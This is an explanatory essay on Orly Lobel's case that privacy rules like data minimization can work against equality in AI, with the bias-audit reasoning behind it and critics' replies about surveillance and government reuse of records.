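# Orly Lobel's argument that privacy protection can conflict with equality in AI

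## Who Orly Lobel is and which privacy rules she questions

Orly Lobel is a law professor at the University of San Diego who writes on employment, technology and regulation. In a series of texts since 2020, she has argued that laws limiting the collection of personal data can work against equality. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from data and tend to work poorly for groups that seldom appear in it. Regulators also need to know who received what before they can find discrimination. The rule Lobel questions most often is data minimization, under which an organization may collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Many privacy advocates think such limits protect the same vulnerable groups that concern her. Lobel accepts that privacy matters, but she wants the law to require fuller data on people whom existing records leave out, and to regulate how organizations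 use data more than how much they collect.

### An employment lawyer's interest in data

Lobel studied workplace law before she turned to privacy and AI. Her curriculum vitae lists service as an intelligence commander with 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, a clerkship at the Supreme Court of Israel in 1998–99, and a 2006 Harvard doctorate on administrative governance and workplace regulation. She joined the San Diego faculty in 2005 and became founding director of its Center for Employment and Labor Policy in 2022. Much of her scholarship criticizes noncompete agreements, which bar employees from moving to a rival firm, and nondisclosure agreements, which bar them from sharing certain information. She objects to both partly because they let a company withhold knowledge that others could use. Her 2013 book on the subject is titled *Talent Wants to Be Free*, a phrase she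 later adapted to data.

Lobel cannot say much about her military work, but in SuperDataScience's *The Equality Machine* (2022), a podcast interview, she called it her first encounter with the power of data mining, for good and for bad. She recalled her unit as the one place in the military that was very gender equal, because people there worked with their minds and left a digital record of what each had contributed. One person's memory of one unit is weak evidence about technology in general, but it shows where she got her intuition that a record can protect someone whose work others would overlook.

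### *The Equality Machine* and the texts around it

Lobel set out her general view in *The Equality Machine: Harnessing Digital Technology for a Brighter, More Inclusive Future*, which PublicAffairs published in October 2022. The book argues that AI can reduce inequality if people design and govern it for that purpose. In 2023, scholars discussed the book in an online symposium of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. In the symposium's introduction, *Can We Build an Equality Machine?*, Rachel Arnow-Richman took the book's central claim to be that AI is better than the human mind at identifying and correcting embedded bias. People act on stereotypes they can neither observe nor fully understand, but when a machine produces racist or sexist output, engineers can at least examine it, trace its cause and change the system. Arnow-Richman added that Lobel's hope for AI depends on money, legislation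 and independent oversight, among other things.

Lobel therefore compares an algorithm with what came before it, and a flawed one may still deserve a place if it is safer and fairer. In the book, she acknowledges that technology can repeat and worsen existing injustice, and she offers nine guiding principles for avoiding that. The fifth, that society should collect the data that enables it to identify inequality, leads to the quarrel over privacy. In *The Health Equity Machine?*, a contribution to the same symposium, Jessica Roberts, a health law scholar at the University of Houston, quotes the book's brief explanation, "we cannot correct what we don't measure." Roberts notes that this is why Lobel rejects "blindness" as a route to equality, meaning hiding race or sex from whoever makes a decision.

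Lobel developed her privacy argument over several years. In *Knowledge Pays*, published in the *Columbia Law Review* in 2020, she argued that wage discrimination had survived more than fifty years of equal pay law largely because employers hold the salary figures, which makes unequal pay hard to identify and harder to prove. In a 2021 essay, "Biopolitical Opportunities", she urged governments to use the kind of data that companies extract for profit to enforce the law, narrow pay gaps and track a pandemic. The book extended the argument to health care, hiring, bail decisions and dating apps, and treated data collection as a matter of principle. In *The Problem With Too Much Data Privacy*, published in *TIME* on October 27, 2022, she directly criticized data minimization and proposed that lawmakers regulate misuse instead of banning collection. *The Law of AI for Good*, published in the *Florida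 Law Review* in 2023, proposed a legal right to complete and connected datasets, which she calls "data maximization" and offers as a complement to data minimization.

*Knowledge Pays* defends laws that forbid employers to ask applicants about their past pay, since a low salary otherwise follows a woman from one job to the next. In 2020, Lobel wanted workers to have more pay information, which they could use to bargain and to sue, and wanted the firms that hire them to have less. By 2023 she was less sure of such bans. She cites several empirical studies suggesting that a ban on asking about past salary, or about a criminal record, may widen the gaps it was supposed to close. She treats this as an empirical question that depends on how people hold and use the information in each setting.

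She has since turned to AI regulation as a whole. The University of San Diego School of Law lists articles she published in 2024 and 2025 on AI and the future of work, the range of tools governments use to regulate AI, and how countries prepare for it.

### How a system learns, and what a bias audit needs

Most current AI uses machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build a program that recognizes cancerous moles, for example, developers collect thousands of photographs, each labeled "cancerous" or "harmless". The program guesses the label for a photograph, compares its guess with the correct label, adjusts its internal settings, and repeats this until its guesses mostly match. It can then classify new photographs. But if nearly all the training photographs show pale skin, the program will classify moles on dark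 skin poorly because it had few such examples to learn from. Lobel uses mole detection in her book to make this point.

In such a case, the developers lack representative data, in which each group appears often enough, and accurately enough, for the system to work well for it. Roberts separates gaps in the records from bias in them, and gives pain as an example of bias. Health care providers are known to underdiagnose and undertreat pain in women and in patients of color. A system that learns from those providers' charts will underestimate pain in the same patients, and adding more charts of the same kind would not fix this. Collecting more data therefore addresses gaps much more directly than it addresses bias.

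Problems can also arise when designers use a proxy, a recorded feature that stands in for an unrecorded one. Roberts and Lobel both discuss an algorithm meant to help health care providers decide which patients should get extra care. Medical need is hard to measure, so the designers used medical cost instead. The algorithm may have predicted costs quite well, but cost was a poor measure of need because people who cannot afford treatment have low bills even when they are very ill. One study found that an algorithm of this kind missed more than half of the Black patients whom extra care could have helped.

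Finding failures like these requires a bias audit, which compares a system's results or error rates across groups. The audit depends on knowing who belongs to which group. In a made-up example, the mole program gives the right answer for 910 of 1,000 patients, so a clinic that keeps no record of skin tone sees a system that is right 91 percent of the time. If the clinic recorded skin tone, it might find that the program was right for 855 of the 900 patients with light skin, or 95 percent, but for only 55 of the 100 with dark skin. The overall figure was correct, but the clinic could not tell from it that the program did little better than a coin toss for patients with dark skin.

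The column missing from that clinic's files would hold demographic data, which is information on a person's race, ethnicity, sex, age, disability or similar group membership. In her SuperDataScience interview, Lobel argued that developers should collect this information, even where the law treats it as too sensitive to gather, so that they can check a system's output for disparate impact. Disparate impact is a heavier burden on one group, whether or not anyone intended it. She argued that anonymous data leaves developers with nothing to learn from.

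Auditors whose data omits a trait such as race sometimes use a proxy, for example by estimating race from surname and address. Roberts retells a case from Lobel's book in which researchers used pronouns to identify gender. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a database of incidents involving medical devices but does not explicitly record the patient's gender there. Computer scientists wrote an algorithm that searched the reports for gendered pronouns, and found that of 340,000 reports of injury or death, 67 percent involved women. The case supports Lobel's argument, since the disparity stayed hidden because gender was not recorded. It also complicates her argument a little, because the researchers found the disparity without that record, using the existing text of the reports.

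An audit may also reveal a disparity that does not come from prediction errors. Roberts mentions scheduling software that double-books appointments with patients who are likely to miss them. Patients of color miss more appointments because of structural barriers outside their control, so the software can predict correctly and still double-book them more often. A clinic could pass this software if it compared only error rates, but not if it compared how often each group was double-booked. Both comparisons require the clinic to know or estimate each patient's race.

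### The rules Lobel objects to

Her main European target is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's central privacy law, which lawmakers adopted in 2016 and which took effect in 2018. Lobel describes the law as starting from a ban on collecting or using personal data unless one of the grounds it allows applies. Its default is data minimization, on the reasoning that nobody can steal, sell or misuse a record that an organization never made. The harms listed in the GDPR include identity theft, fraud, financial loss, damage to reputation and discrimination. The law also specifically mentions the risks of profiling, in which an organization analyzes or predicts, for example, a person's performance at work, economic situation, health, behavior or movements.

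The GDPR's list therefore includes discrimination. Lobel shares that concern but disagrees with the law's remedy. She objects that the law addresses the dangers of collecting data but not the dangers of failing to collect it. In an interview with the privacy scholar Daniel Solove, she described data minimization as a blunt default that may slow the training of better algorithms, and called for data collection "alongside" data protection.

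A second GDPR rule concerns kinds of data instead of amounts. It bans by default the processing of special category data, the personal data that EU law protects most strictly. This category covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, health, sex life and sexual orientation. Lobel regards the exceptions as narrow and mostly tied to health and research. The ban is meant to protect people from employers, insurers or hostile governments that could easily use such information against them.

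Minimization limits how many records a developer may gather and how much each may contain, which affects whether the data can be representative. The ban on special category data affects whether an auditor may know a person's group, but it does not cover sex or age. A European company that wants to compare how its hiring software treats men and women must satisfy the general rules, including minimization. To compare ethnic groups, it must also find an exception to the ban. Lobel's complaint about sensitive data is therefore stronger for race, health and sexual orientation than for sex, although many of her examples concern women.

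In the United States, Lobel questions the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill that did not become law. It would have applied to almost any organization, including nonprofits, under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It would have covered any information that someone could reasonably link to a person or a device. Its minimization clause, which Lobel quotes from a summary of the draft, would have limited collection to what was "reasonably necessary, proportionate, and limited" to provide a product or service the individual requested, or for a purpose the Act expressly permitted. The limits would have been stricter for browsing history, location, health information and biometric data.

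The bill would have supplemented the FTC's long-favored approach of "notice and consent," in which a company announces what it collects and the customer clicks to agree. The minimization duty would have applied whatever the customer had clicked. In endorsing the bill, the Biden administration argued that the burden should be on platforms to collect less, not on Americans to read the fine print. Lobel shares the administration's distrust of consent forms, observing in her *TIME* essay that people rarely read them and that many readily give up privacy for some perceived benefit. The bill's drafters concluded from the failure of consent that companies should collect less data, while Lobel concluded that the law should focus on how companies use data after collecting it. Congress did not enact the minimization duty, so of the two minimization rules she criticizes, only the European one took effect.

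## Lobel's case that too little data can harm marginalized groups

Lobel defends wider data collection most fully in *The Law of AI for Good*, in a part headed "A Right to Data Collection." Lobel does not number her premises there, but the argument rests on five:

1. AI systems and public budgets serve people worse when data on them is scarce.
2. Nobody can correct a bias without measuring it, and measuring it requires demographic data.
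3. Privacy law takes account of the risks of collecting data, but not of the risks of failing to collect it.
4. Privacy has often shielded powerful people from scrutiny.
5. Consent, the usual safeguard, protects individuals poorly.

Lobel concludes that the law should sometimes require organizations to collect data, and should protect people mainly by controlling what happens to the data afterward. She argues for collecting more because some people are missing from the data and some bias goes unmeasured. She uses the other three premises to challenge the assumption that collecting less is the safe choice for vulnerable people.

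### People missing from the data

Lobel's main example comes from medicine. For decades, researchers left women and minorities out of clinical trials, so the medical data that developers now use to train algorithms describes some patients much better than others. Ending the exclusion would not fully solve the problem because, as Lobel points out, a majority population by definition has more data to study. If a group makes up 1 percent of patients, a representative sample of 10,000 records will include only about 100 of its members, which may be too few for a system to learn from. A developer who wants the system to work for that group has to seek out more of its members. This is partly why Lobel wants a duty to collect data as well as a ban on leaving people out.

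Missing data can also deprive people of money and services when no AI is involved. Boston used an app called Street Bump, which detected potholes through drivers' phones. A street where few people own smartphones will produce few reports however bad its surface is, so the city may send its repair crews elsewhere. Lobel takes the example from the scholar Kate Crawford, who wrote of "dark zones or shadows" in which data collectors overlook some communities. The example shows that data can influence where a city spends money, but it gives less support to collecting *personal* data. A city could put sensors on its own vehicles and drive them down every street to find potholes without recording anything about residents.

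Among other works, Lobel cites Jonas Lerman's *Big Data and Its Exclusions* (2013). Lerman, then a US State Department lawyer, imagined two people. A well-off woman in Manhattan leaves records all day through her phone, bank cards, store loyalty cards and toll transponder. A man in Camden, New Jersey, works part-time for cash, owns no phone or computer, and pays his bus fare in coins and bills. Companies and governments that plan from such records will take account of her habits and overlook his. Stores may not open in his neighborhood, and public services may not reach it.

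Lerman also explained why a bigger dataset would not necessarily help the man in Camden. Big data enthusiasts tended to accept messy records because they expected errors to cancel out in a large enough dataset. Random errors may cancel out, but people who are missing because of poverty or where they live are not missing at random. Adding a million records from people like the woman in Manhattan would make the man in Camden a smaller share of the data.

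### Measuring bias before correcting it

The mole clinic described earlier could not see that its program failed one group. A second invented example shows how such a gap can last even while developers improve a system. Suppose that 1,000 people with cancer go through a screening tool, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. The tool finds 855 of the cancers in group A and 60 of those in group B. Its overall detection rate is an average weighted by the size of each group:

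0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

Unless the clinic records group membership, it sees only the overall rate of 91.5 percent, which could also come from a tool that works equally well for everyone. Group B has a tenth of the cancers but accounts for 40 of the 85 that the tool misses. The overall rate is also a poor guide to what needs fixing. Raising group A's rate by two points, to 97 percent, raises the overall rate by 1.8 points. For the same improvement, the developers would have to raise group B's rate from 60 to 78 percent. A team that judges itself by the overall rate will probably work on group A.

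The clinic also needs to know which patients actually had cancer, including those the tool cleared. That information may be in another hospital's files, which is a practical reason to want datasets that are connected as well as complete.

Lobel also applies her argument to pay, having already argued that employers' control of salary figures helps unequal pay persist. She proposes giving regulators and workers more of this information. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, would collect salary data broken down by sex and race. Workers would also share their pay on sites such as Glassdoor, which has a calculator called "Know Your Worth." She also points to software from companies such as Syndio that checks pay and hiring for gaps by sex and race, and that employers can run continuously instead of once a year. Pay may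 be the easiest of her examples to reconcile with privacy. A regulator can look for gaps in figures grouped by job, sex and race without publishing anyone's salary, and the secrecy lost would mostly be the employer's.

Lobel notes that many statutes make it unlawful to ask about race or gender. Lawmakers wrote these rules to keep prejudice out of decisions, but the rules can also leave auditors without the data they need to compare groups. She goes further, arguing that the best way to prevent discrimination may be to let an algorithm collect and mine information about gender and race.

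Stephanie Bornstein, a law professor at the University of Florida, reviewed Lobel's book for the Yale symposium in *The Machine in the Mirror* and found examples in it both for and against withholding information about people. She reports that the book describes an emerging consensus among computer scientists that directing an algorithm's outputs is better than restricting its inputs. Amazon abandoned a hiring tool that had learned from the records of mostly male employees to mark candidates down for signs that they were women. Yet the book also praises companies such as Pymetrics, which test applicants with video games, hide their identity from the employer, and say that this leads to more diverse hiring.

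These examples are compatible because an employer can hide a trait from whoever makes the decision and still keep it in a separate file for an auditor. Measuring bias requires demographic data, but decisions may sometimes be better without it. Lobel's case for collecting the data is therefore stronger than her case for giving it to the algorithm.

Correcting a bias can take more data than finding it. Roberts describes software in which one algorithm detects a bias and a second adjusts the results to compensate. In the invented clinic, the second algorithm might flag scans from group B at a lower level of suspicion, which would catch more of that group's cancers but also raise more false alarms. The clinic would need to know every new patient's group, whereas an audit could use only a sample. Roberts adds that both detection and correction are hard without reliable, representative data.

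### The cost of not collecting

Lobel extends her complaint about the GDPR to the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which give privacy a leading place but include no right to full and representative data collection. She argues that if an employer has no data on an applicant because of a privacy rule, it will still judge the applicant in some other way, which may be less fair. In an old-fashioned interview, for example, the interviewer relies on a mixture of fact, fiction, bias and noise.

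Lobel also thinks that people describe the stakes too narrowly. They usually weigh privacy against cheaper services, convenience and personalized products, which makes it easy to side with privacy. She asks what happens when the data would instead improve health, safety or equality, so that one fundamental right competes with another. In her *TIME* essay, she gives the example of governments tracking the spread of COVID-19, which had a collective benefit. Health officials could respond to an outbreak only where they could detect one, and a neighborhood with little testing might look healthy because nobody had counted its cases.

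Lobel discussed the book in McKinsey's interview *In defense of big data*, where she said that people should be "equally worried" about data that goes uncollected, and that overprotection has losers just as underprotection does. It is hard to deny that both have losers, but this does not show that they deserve equal worry. Lobel does not estimate how common or serious each kind of harm is, so her examples support taking both seriously more than they support giving them equal weight.

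Lobel applies the idea to facial recognition, where privacy advocates have gone furthest. When the 2022 *TIME* essay appeared, 20 US cities and counties had banned their governments from using the technology, and California had adopted a three-year moratorium on its use in police body cameras. Lobel attributes the bans to two fears. The technology has been less accurate on the faces of minority groups, which has led to false matches and arrests, and it increases surveillance of everyone. She replies that outright bans will harm the same groups by stalling work that could make the technology more accurate. Bans also give up the technology's benefits. Cameras can warn a victim of domestic violence that an abuser is trespassing, and can record abuses of power by police. Investigators can search for missing children by pairing face recognition with AI images of how a child would look years later.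 Other uses help people with impaired vision and support the diagnosis of rare genetic disorders. Lobel wants the law to allow the technology under safe conditions and restrictions.

More representative training data would address the fear about accuracy but not the fear about surveillance, because a system that recognizes every group equally well is also better at tracking every group. Some critics therefore want the technology banned no matter how accurate it becomes. One of them is the philosopher Evan Selinger, who interviewed Lobel for the Boston Globe's *Is digital privacy overrated?* (2022). Lobel's reply to the surveillance fear has to rest on her restrictions, which the essay does not specify.

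### Who has benefited from privacy and consent

Lobel also questions privacy's reputation as a protection for the weak. She draws on feminist theorists who argued that the privacy of the home historically served men because it hid abuse from the state. She adds that elites developed the "right to be left alone" for themselves, and that the rich and famous still use privacy against the public's right to know. In *TIME*, she calls the nondisclosure agreement an offshoot of privacy, which connects this criticism to her earlier work on employers' secrets. She also argues there that basing abortion rights on privacy in law did little for them, and that health, equality and dignity would have been better grounds.

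This history counts against the claim that stronger privacy always helps vulnerable people, a claim Lobel calls "simply not true." It is weaker evidence about data minimization, because "privacy" covers different practices. A husband who shuts out the police and a company that silences its staff are both hiding their own conduct, whereas a minimization rule mostly restricts what organizations may learn about their customers, patients and workers, who are usually the weaker party.

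Lobel also criticizes the role of consent in current law. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, relies on notice and consent, much as the FTC does. People seldom read consent forms, and Lobel concludes that the present approach blocks socially useful data collection without giving individuals or historically oppressed communities any meaningful assurance.

Lobel overstates the role of consent in Europe, however, when she describes the GDPR as an opt-in, contractual regime. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for processing personal data, and data minimization applies under all six.

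### What data maximization would require

Lobel's remedy, data maximization, combines a duty to collect fuller information with a right to be included when organizations collect data. Lobel uses the Freedom of Information Act to illustrate the gap this would fill. US courts read that law as giving the public a right to see records an agency already has, but not as requiring the agency to create any. An agency that has never recorded race therefore has no data on race to disclose, and failing to record it is usually legal under present law.

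Lobel would apply the idea well beyond health, to other worthy purposes such as preventing trafficking and hate crimes, making workplaces more equal, improving road safety, and widening access to education. She concedes that European authorities could read the GDPR's exceptions broadly enough to allow much of this, and that the outcome will depend on how each country applies the law. But she thinks a broad reading is unlikely while the default favors privacy and the political mood is hostile to technology.

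Public access is another part of the remedy. Roberts quotes the book's proposal that governments make existing datasets easier for everyone to use for research and monitoring, and pay for fuller ones. The economic reason, according to the *TIME* essay, is that data, unlike fuel or fish, does not run out when people use it and becomes more valuable as it grows. For example, two hospitals can learn from the same scans without leaving less for a third.

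To protect the people in these datasets, Lobel would regulate misuse. She also accepts several technical safeguards:

- **Anonymization.** The essay links to work on differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data.
- **Security.** She wants the collection itself to be safe, and in *The Law of AI for Good* she calls for public investment in secured data infrastructure.
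- **Synthetic data.** A program generates artificial records that resemble real ones, and developers train their systems on those. Lobel thinks this can ease some of the tension, but says that innovation will still need real data.

Although Lobel objected to anonymous data in the SuperDataScience interview, she can consistently accept the removal of names while objecting to the removal of race or sex. But anonymization and added noise tend to work least well for the groups she most wants to count. A few demographic details can identify a member of a small group even without a name, and noise distorts small groups more. Shifting a count by five hardly matters among 900 patients, but it can matter a good deal among 100.

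Lobel also leaves basic features of the right undefined. She says the law should consider it "under certain conditions" but does not say what they are. She does not say whether the duty would fall on governments, companies or both, how complete a dataset would have to be, or who would pay to complete it. She also does not say whether a person could refuse to be included. A right to be included sounds like something its holder may waive, but the dataset would stay incomplete if enough members of a group did so. If nobody could waive it, the right would work as an obligation. She does not list the misuses she would punish or set penalties for them.

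Lobel writes that under "conditions of democratic trust," millions of surveillance cameras could become "not Big Brother but a kindly and watchful uncle or aunt," a phrase she borrows from the legal writer Jeffrey Rosen. Her proposal therefore depends on a level of trust that she says oppressed communities have historical reasons to withhold.

Lerman shared Lobel's worry about exclusion but did not support compulsory collection. He argued that a law requiring organizations to collect data proportionally from racial and economic groups would force them to find out a person's race or class before deciding whether to collect anything else, which he called a double intrusion on privacy. He instead proposed a principle of "data antisubordination," which would require governments, and to some degree companies, to guarantee that people are not treated worse because they have few records. Boston,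 for example, would have to repair roads fairly in a neighborhood without smartphones but could choose how to find the potholes. This principle suits public services well but would do less for a cancer screening tool, which cannot work equally well for all patients until it has been trained on data from enough of them.

### Launching first and filling the gaps later

Roberts and her colleague Peter Salib have proposed a more specific duty for health AI. Developers could build a product from existing data and sell it once it was safe and reliable for the people that data represents. They would then have a fixed period from launch to collect the data needed to serve other populations. Roberts explains that income from the first version could help pay for this extra work. The proposal specifies who must collect the data and where the money could come from, both of which Lobel leaves open.

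Roberts cites the precedent of Myriad Genetics, a testing company that in 2018 released a genetic test accurate only for women of exclusively European ancestry. After a public outcry, it worked with the Cleveland Clinic to obtain more data, and then offered a test accurate for "any and all interested women." The case shows that a company can close such a gap after launch, but it is weak evidence of how a company under less public pressure would respond to a legal deadline. The people already missing from the data would also have to wait longest for the product, and a doctor might use it on them anyway in the meantime. Roberts calls the solution perhaps imperfect.

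### Lobel's statements in 2024

Lobel later wrote more about automation, but her view of data did not change. In a September post on the University of Oxford's law faculty blog, Lobel (2024) listed four reforms, none directly about data collection: requiring AI where it consistently outperforms people, building rational trust in it, managing its effects on jobs, and reconsidering blanket rules that make organizations disclose its use.

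In *Automation Rights*, a December essay for the *University of Chicago Law Review Online*, Lobel (2024) named the "privileging of privacy" as one of the flaws in AI policy. She wrote that an outsized and often misleading fear of losing privacy had contributed to the shortage of laws requiring fuller data collection. She again criticized bans on facial recognition, this time including the one in Portland, Oregon, which extends to private companies in public places. She argued that avoiding profiling and exclusion more often than not requires more complete data and public datasets.

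In 2023 she had asked agencies to help industries identify the best software for finding pay gaps, and in the new essay she said that the law should require employers to use it. She also argued against a general right to know that AI has made a decision or produced a text. That position makes her approach to privacy harder to carry out, because a law that punishes misuse of data instead of limiting its collection depends on someone noticing the misuse. People who do not know that an algorithm was used to judge them are unlikely to complain, so regulators and auditors would have to find more of the misuse themselves.

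## The critics' case that more data can harm the people it counts

Lobel would let organizations collect more data and rely on the law to catch misuse afterward. Her critics doubt that this protects the people she wants to count. Few of them have answered her directly, and those who have mostly write about inequality or the power of technology companies rather than privacy. Writers who are not responding to her make a fuller argument for limiting collection, and recent lawsuits over US health and tax records test that argument.

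### Critics who answered Lobel

Evan Selinger, a scholar in residence at the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, raised the privacy objection with Lobel in a November 2022 interview for the Boston Globe. He wrote in his introduction that facial recognition has no place in a just society. The rest of the piece is questions and answers, so he neither developed that argument nor disputed her replies.

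Lobel said yes when Selinger asked whether she thought the value of privacy was overstated. As an example, she said the government should have run mandatory, centralized contact tracing through people's phones during COVID-19. She called the warning that surveillance is particularly bad for vulnerable people "descriptively incorrect in a lot of contexts," and complained that people seldom specify which harms they fear. She even defended software that reads emotion in job applicants' faces, comparing it with the people who now do the hiring. She had sat on appointment committees where a colleague objected that a woman of color did not have the right "affect."

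Lobel made one exception, thinking it reasonable to keep AI from screening professors' material for bias, even though the technology could supply a lot of information, because universities promote freedom of thought. She therefore accepts that some places deserve protection from monitoring, whatever it might reveal. Selinger makes a similar claim about facial recognition in society generally, and Lobel did not explain in the interview why universities are different.

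Two reviewers come closer to addressing privacy by asking who holds the data. In *Digital dreams*, a review for the magazine *Inside Story*, Julian Vido (2023) discusses the workplace software that Lobel's book describes. Some of it scans all of a company's communications for signs of misconduct, and some lets employees report harassment or keep their own records of it. Vido observes that the employer almost always seems to hold this sensitive material, at a time when American workers have lost much of their ability to act together. Vido doubts that giving employers more data and control will make workplaces more equal, but does not discuss Lobel's claims about privacy law.

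In *האם מכונת השוויון יכולה לעבוד?* ("Can the equality machine work?"), a Hebrew review, Eran Toch questions whether "perfect information" about salaries or borrowers helps society. Toch writes that Google and Facebook already know a great deal about their users and may use that knowledge mainly to sell advertising and exploit attention. Toch also notes that engineers tend to collect extra information because they develop software under uncertainty. Data minimization is meant to restrain this habit, although Toch does not discuss that rule or any other privacy law.

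Lobel blames excessive concern for privacy in her account of contact tracing, whereas Toch describes a conflict over how the tracing should work, in which Apple and Google defeated the governments of France, Germany and Australia. Toch also points out that a Swiss government tool for checking equal pay, which Lobel's book mentions, operates under a 2020 law that requires larger companies to analyze their pay and report the results to employees and shareholders. That legal duty may matter as much as the data.

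The other two reviews, both from the Yale symposium on Lobel's book, raise no privacy objection. Matthew Bodie, in *Dreams and Dystopia*, argues that Lobel concentrates on race, sex and other identities and leaves class "somewhat in the shadows." He notes that she reports a gender pay gap on Fiverr, a freelance platform she advises, but does not object to its classifying workers as contractors. He contrasts her book with research on Amazon's surveillance of its workers, but treats her call for more public access to private data as a sign of her commitment to equality.

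Oren Tamir and Tomer Kenneth, in *On the Need For (and Difficulties of) Reaching A "Mature Position" About AI*, find Lobel's book complacent in places. Robots may ease the burden of caring for elderly people, for example, but relying on them could deprive society of a chance to rethink how it organizes care. They also defend Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher whom Google fired in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru argued that corporate ethics departments serve corporate interests and that marginalized communities should direct change from outside.

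Lobel answered the symposium in March 2023 in *Reply to the Dream Team*. She told Bodie that she had stated her social democratic values in the book but purposely left some choices open, because societies can reasonably disagree about them. She told Tamir and Kenneth that she took their warning seriously. But she thought that talk of complacency could drive thoughtful people out of technology and leave it to a few, and that critique is easier than building something better. One counterargument, from Vido's review, is that outsiders have won the most significant advances in equality.

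Lobel called privacy a "double-edged sword" and again favored regulating misuse over minimizing data. She did not respond to Vido or Toch, who did not contribute to the symposium, and she did not consider misuse by a government.

### How privacy can protect a vulnerable group

An employer that does not know about an applicant's disability cannot reject the applicant because of it. Antidiscrimination law forbids such a rejection, but the applicant has to discover the reason and prove it, while privacy can prevent the rejection without any proof. The data that auditors need can also help someone discriminate. Keeping that data in a separate file for the auditor reduces the danger only as long as the file stays separate.

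Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) examine this danger in detail in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*. They wrote it for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit funded by foundations and companies. It was published some months before Lobel's book, so it is not a reply to her. They agree that most methods of measuring algorithmic bias need demographic data, and one of their examples supports Lobel. Many US states and localities left race out of their COVID-19 records, which obscured how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were to the virus. But Andrus and Villeneuve argue that better statistical methods and more data will not remove the risks of collection.

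The gravest risk they describe is that a government will use the data to detain or deport people. It may not need a record of someone's immigration status, because it can infer that from other information, such as country of birth, language or contact lists. If enough members of a group share their data, the patterns can also reveal members who refused. Andrus and Villeneuve cite Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants, which bought phone location data to model how undocumented people move. The exposure of people who refused supports Lobel's complaint that individual consent protects people poorly, but it also makes her plan to collect more data riskier.

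People who fear exposure may stop sharing information. When users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had passed their HIV status to analytics companies, far fewer of them disclosed it on the app. The people who withdraw are likely to be those with the most to lose from exposure, so the data Lobel wants would underrepresent them.

In *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law*, Ozer (2025) presents privacy as protection against power. Nicole Ozer founded the technology and civil liberties program at the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California. She recalls that the US government spied on Martin Luther King Jr., the Black Panthers, the women's movement and Native American leaders, among others. In 1972, while that history was fresh, Californians added a right to privacy to their state constitution that restrains both government and business. Ozer argues that most privacy laws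 since then have relied on notice and consent and neglected the discriminatory surveillance of African Americans.

Ozer and Lobel agree that consent forms fail, but Ozer wants laws that limit collection itself. She quotes the legal scholar Arthur Miller, who said of certain sensitive data in 1968 that "we just shouldn't collect it—period!" A year earlier, the privacy scholar Alan Westin had warned that officials would never openly challenge the right to privacy, but would find it less important "in this particular area" than society's need for information. Lobel's method of weighing privacy against health, safety or equality in each setting is open to this objection, because even if each decision is sensible, together they could leave little privacy.

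Ozer's history also gives Lobel some support. The economist Richard Ruggles observed in 1968 that the concern with privacy came from both the civil rights movement and wealthy people who resented reporting their finances, safety standards and employment practices to the government. Lobel's criticism of privacy as a shield for elites fits the second group well. A legislature could take both points seriously by keeping a patient's address confidential while making an employer report its pay by race and sex.

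### Who decides what the groups are

Comparing groups requires defining them and assigning people to them. Andrus and Villeneuve describe three ways to assign people: asking them, having someone else label them, or predicting their group statistically. Asking is usually the most accurate, but many people do not answer. Prediction from surname and zip code can sort people only into six census categories. It puts all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders together, so the average may not show that one community among them is disadvantaged. Systems that infer gender from appearance often misclassify transgender and nonbinary people, who may experience the error as a rejection of who they are.

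Even accurate answers can measure the wrong thing. Suppose a lender approves 50 percent of the applicants whom its staff perceive as Black and 80 percent of everyone else. Of the 200 applicants who describe themselves as Black, the staff perceive only 120 that way, and they perceive nobody else as Black. The lender approves 60 of those 120 and 64 of the other 80:

(60 + 64) / 200 = 62%

An auditor who relies on applicants' descriptions of their own race will compare 62 percent with 80 percent and report an 18-point gap. The gap between applicants the staff perceive as Black and everyone else is 30 points. Collecting self-descriptions from more applicants would not correct this underestimate, because the staff discriminate by perceived race.

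Andrus and Villeneuve also worry about who decides what counts as fair. A company that holds the data can choose a measure that suits it, adjust its system to meet that measure, and call the result fair while doing little for the people affected. Insurers, for instance, have defended charging some groups more by arguing that each person should pay for their own risk. An audit may also distract from whether anyone should use the system at all, a concern Selinger raises about facial recognition.

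The two researchers propose putting conditions on data collection rather than banning it. They recommend arrangements such as data cooperatives, whose members pool their information voluntarily and decide together how others may use it. Some Indigenous tribes, for example, have collected their own data and rejected outsiders' definition of membership by "blood quantum," or share of Indigenous ancestry. The researchers concede that companies are unlikely to work with cooperatives without outside pressure, and that cooperatives would not remove the threat of surveillance.

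Lobel could accept much of this, since she favors democratic deliberation about data. The proposals conflict if her right to be included becomes a duty to be counted, because the cooperatives depend on voluntary membership. In her reply to the symposium, she did not discuss who should define the groups.

### When governments reuse the records

Repurposing data means using it for something other than the purpose it was collected for. Computer scientists repurposed safety reports when they found that most reports of injury or death from medical devices involved women, and Lobel's plans depend on that kind of reuse. But a government can also use records against the people in them.

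The best-known American case is from the Second World War. In 1942, the Census Bureau gave the army tables showing where people of Japanese ancestry lived, in some cases block by block. The army used the tables when it removed more than 100,000 people from the West Coast and confined them in camps. The tables contained no names, so anonymization, one of the safeguards Lobel accepts, would not have protected the group. Congress also loosened the confidentiality rules for census records that year.

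A recent case involves Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. According to the Economic Policy Institute, applicants had been explicitly told that immigration authorities would not use their information. In 2025, the Trump administration reversed that policy and agreed to give ICE personal data on nearly 80 million patients. Fortune (2026) reported that a tool from the data analytics company Palantir uses Medicaid data to map possible deportation targets and scores how likely each address is to be current.

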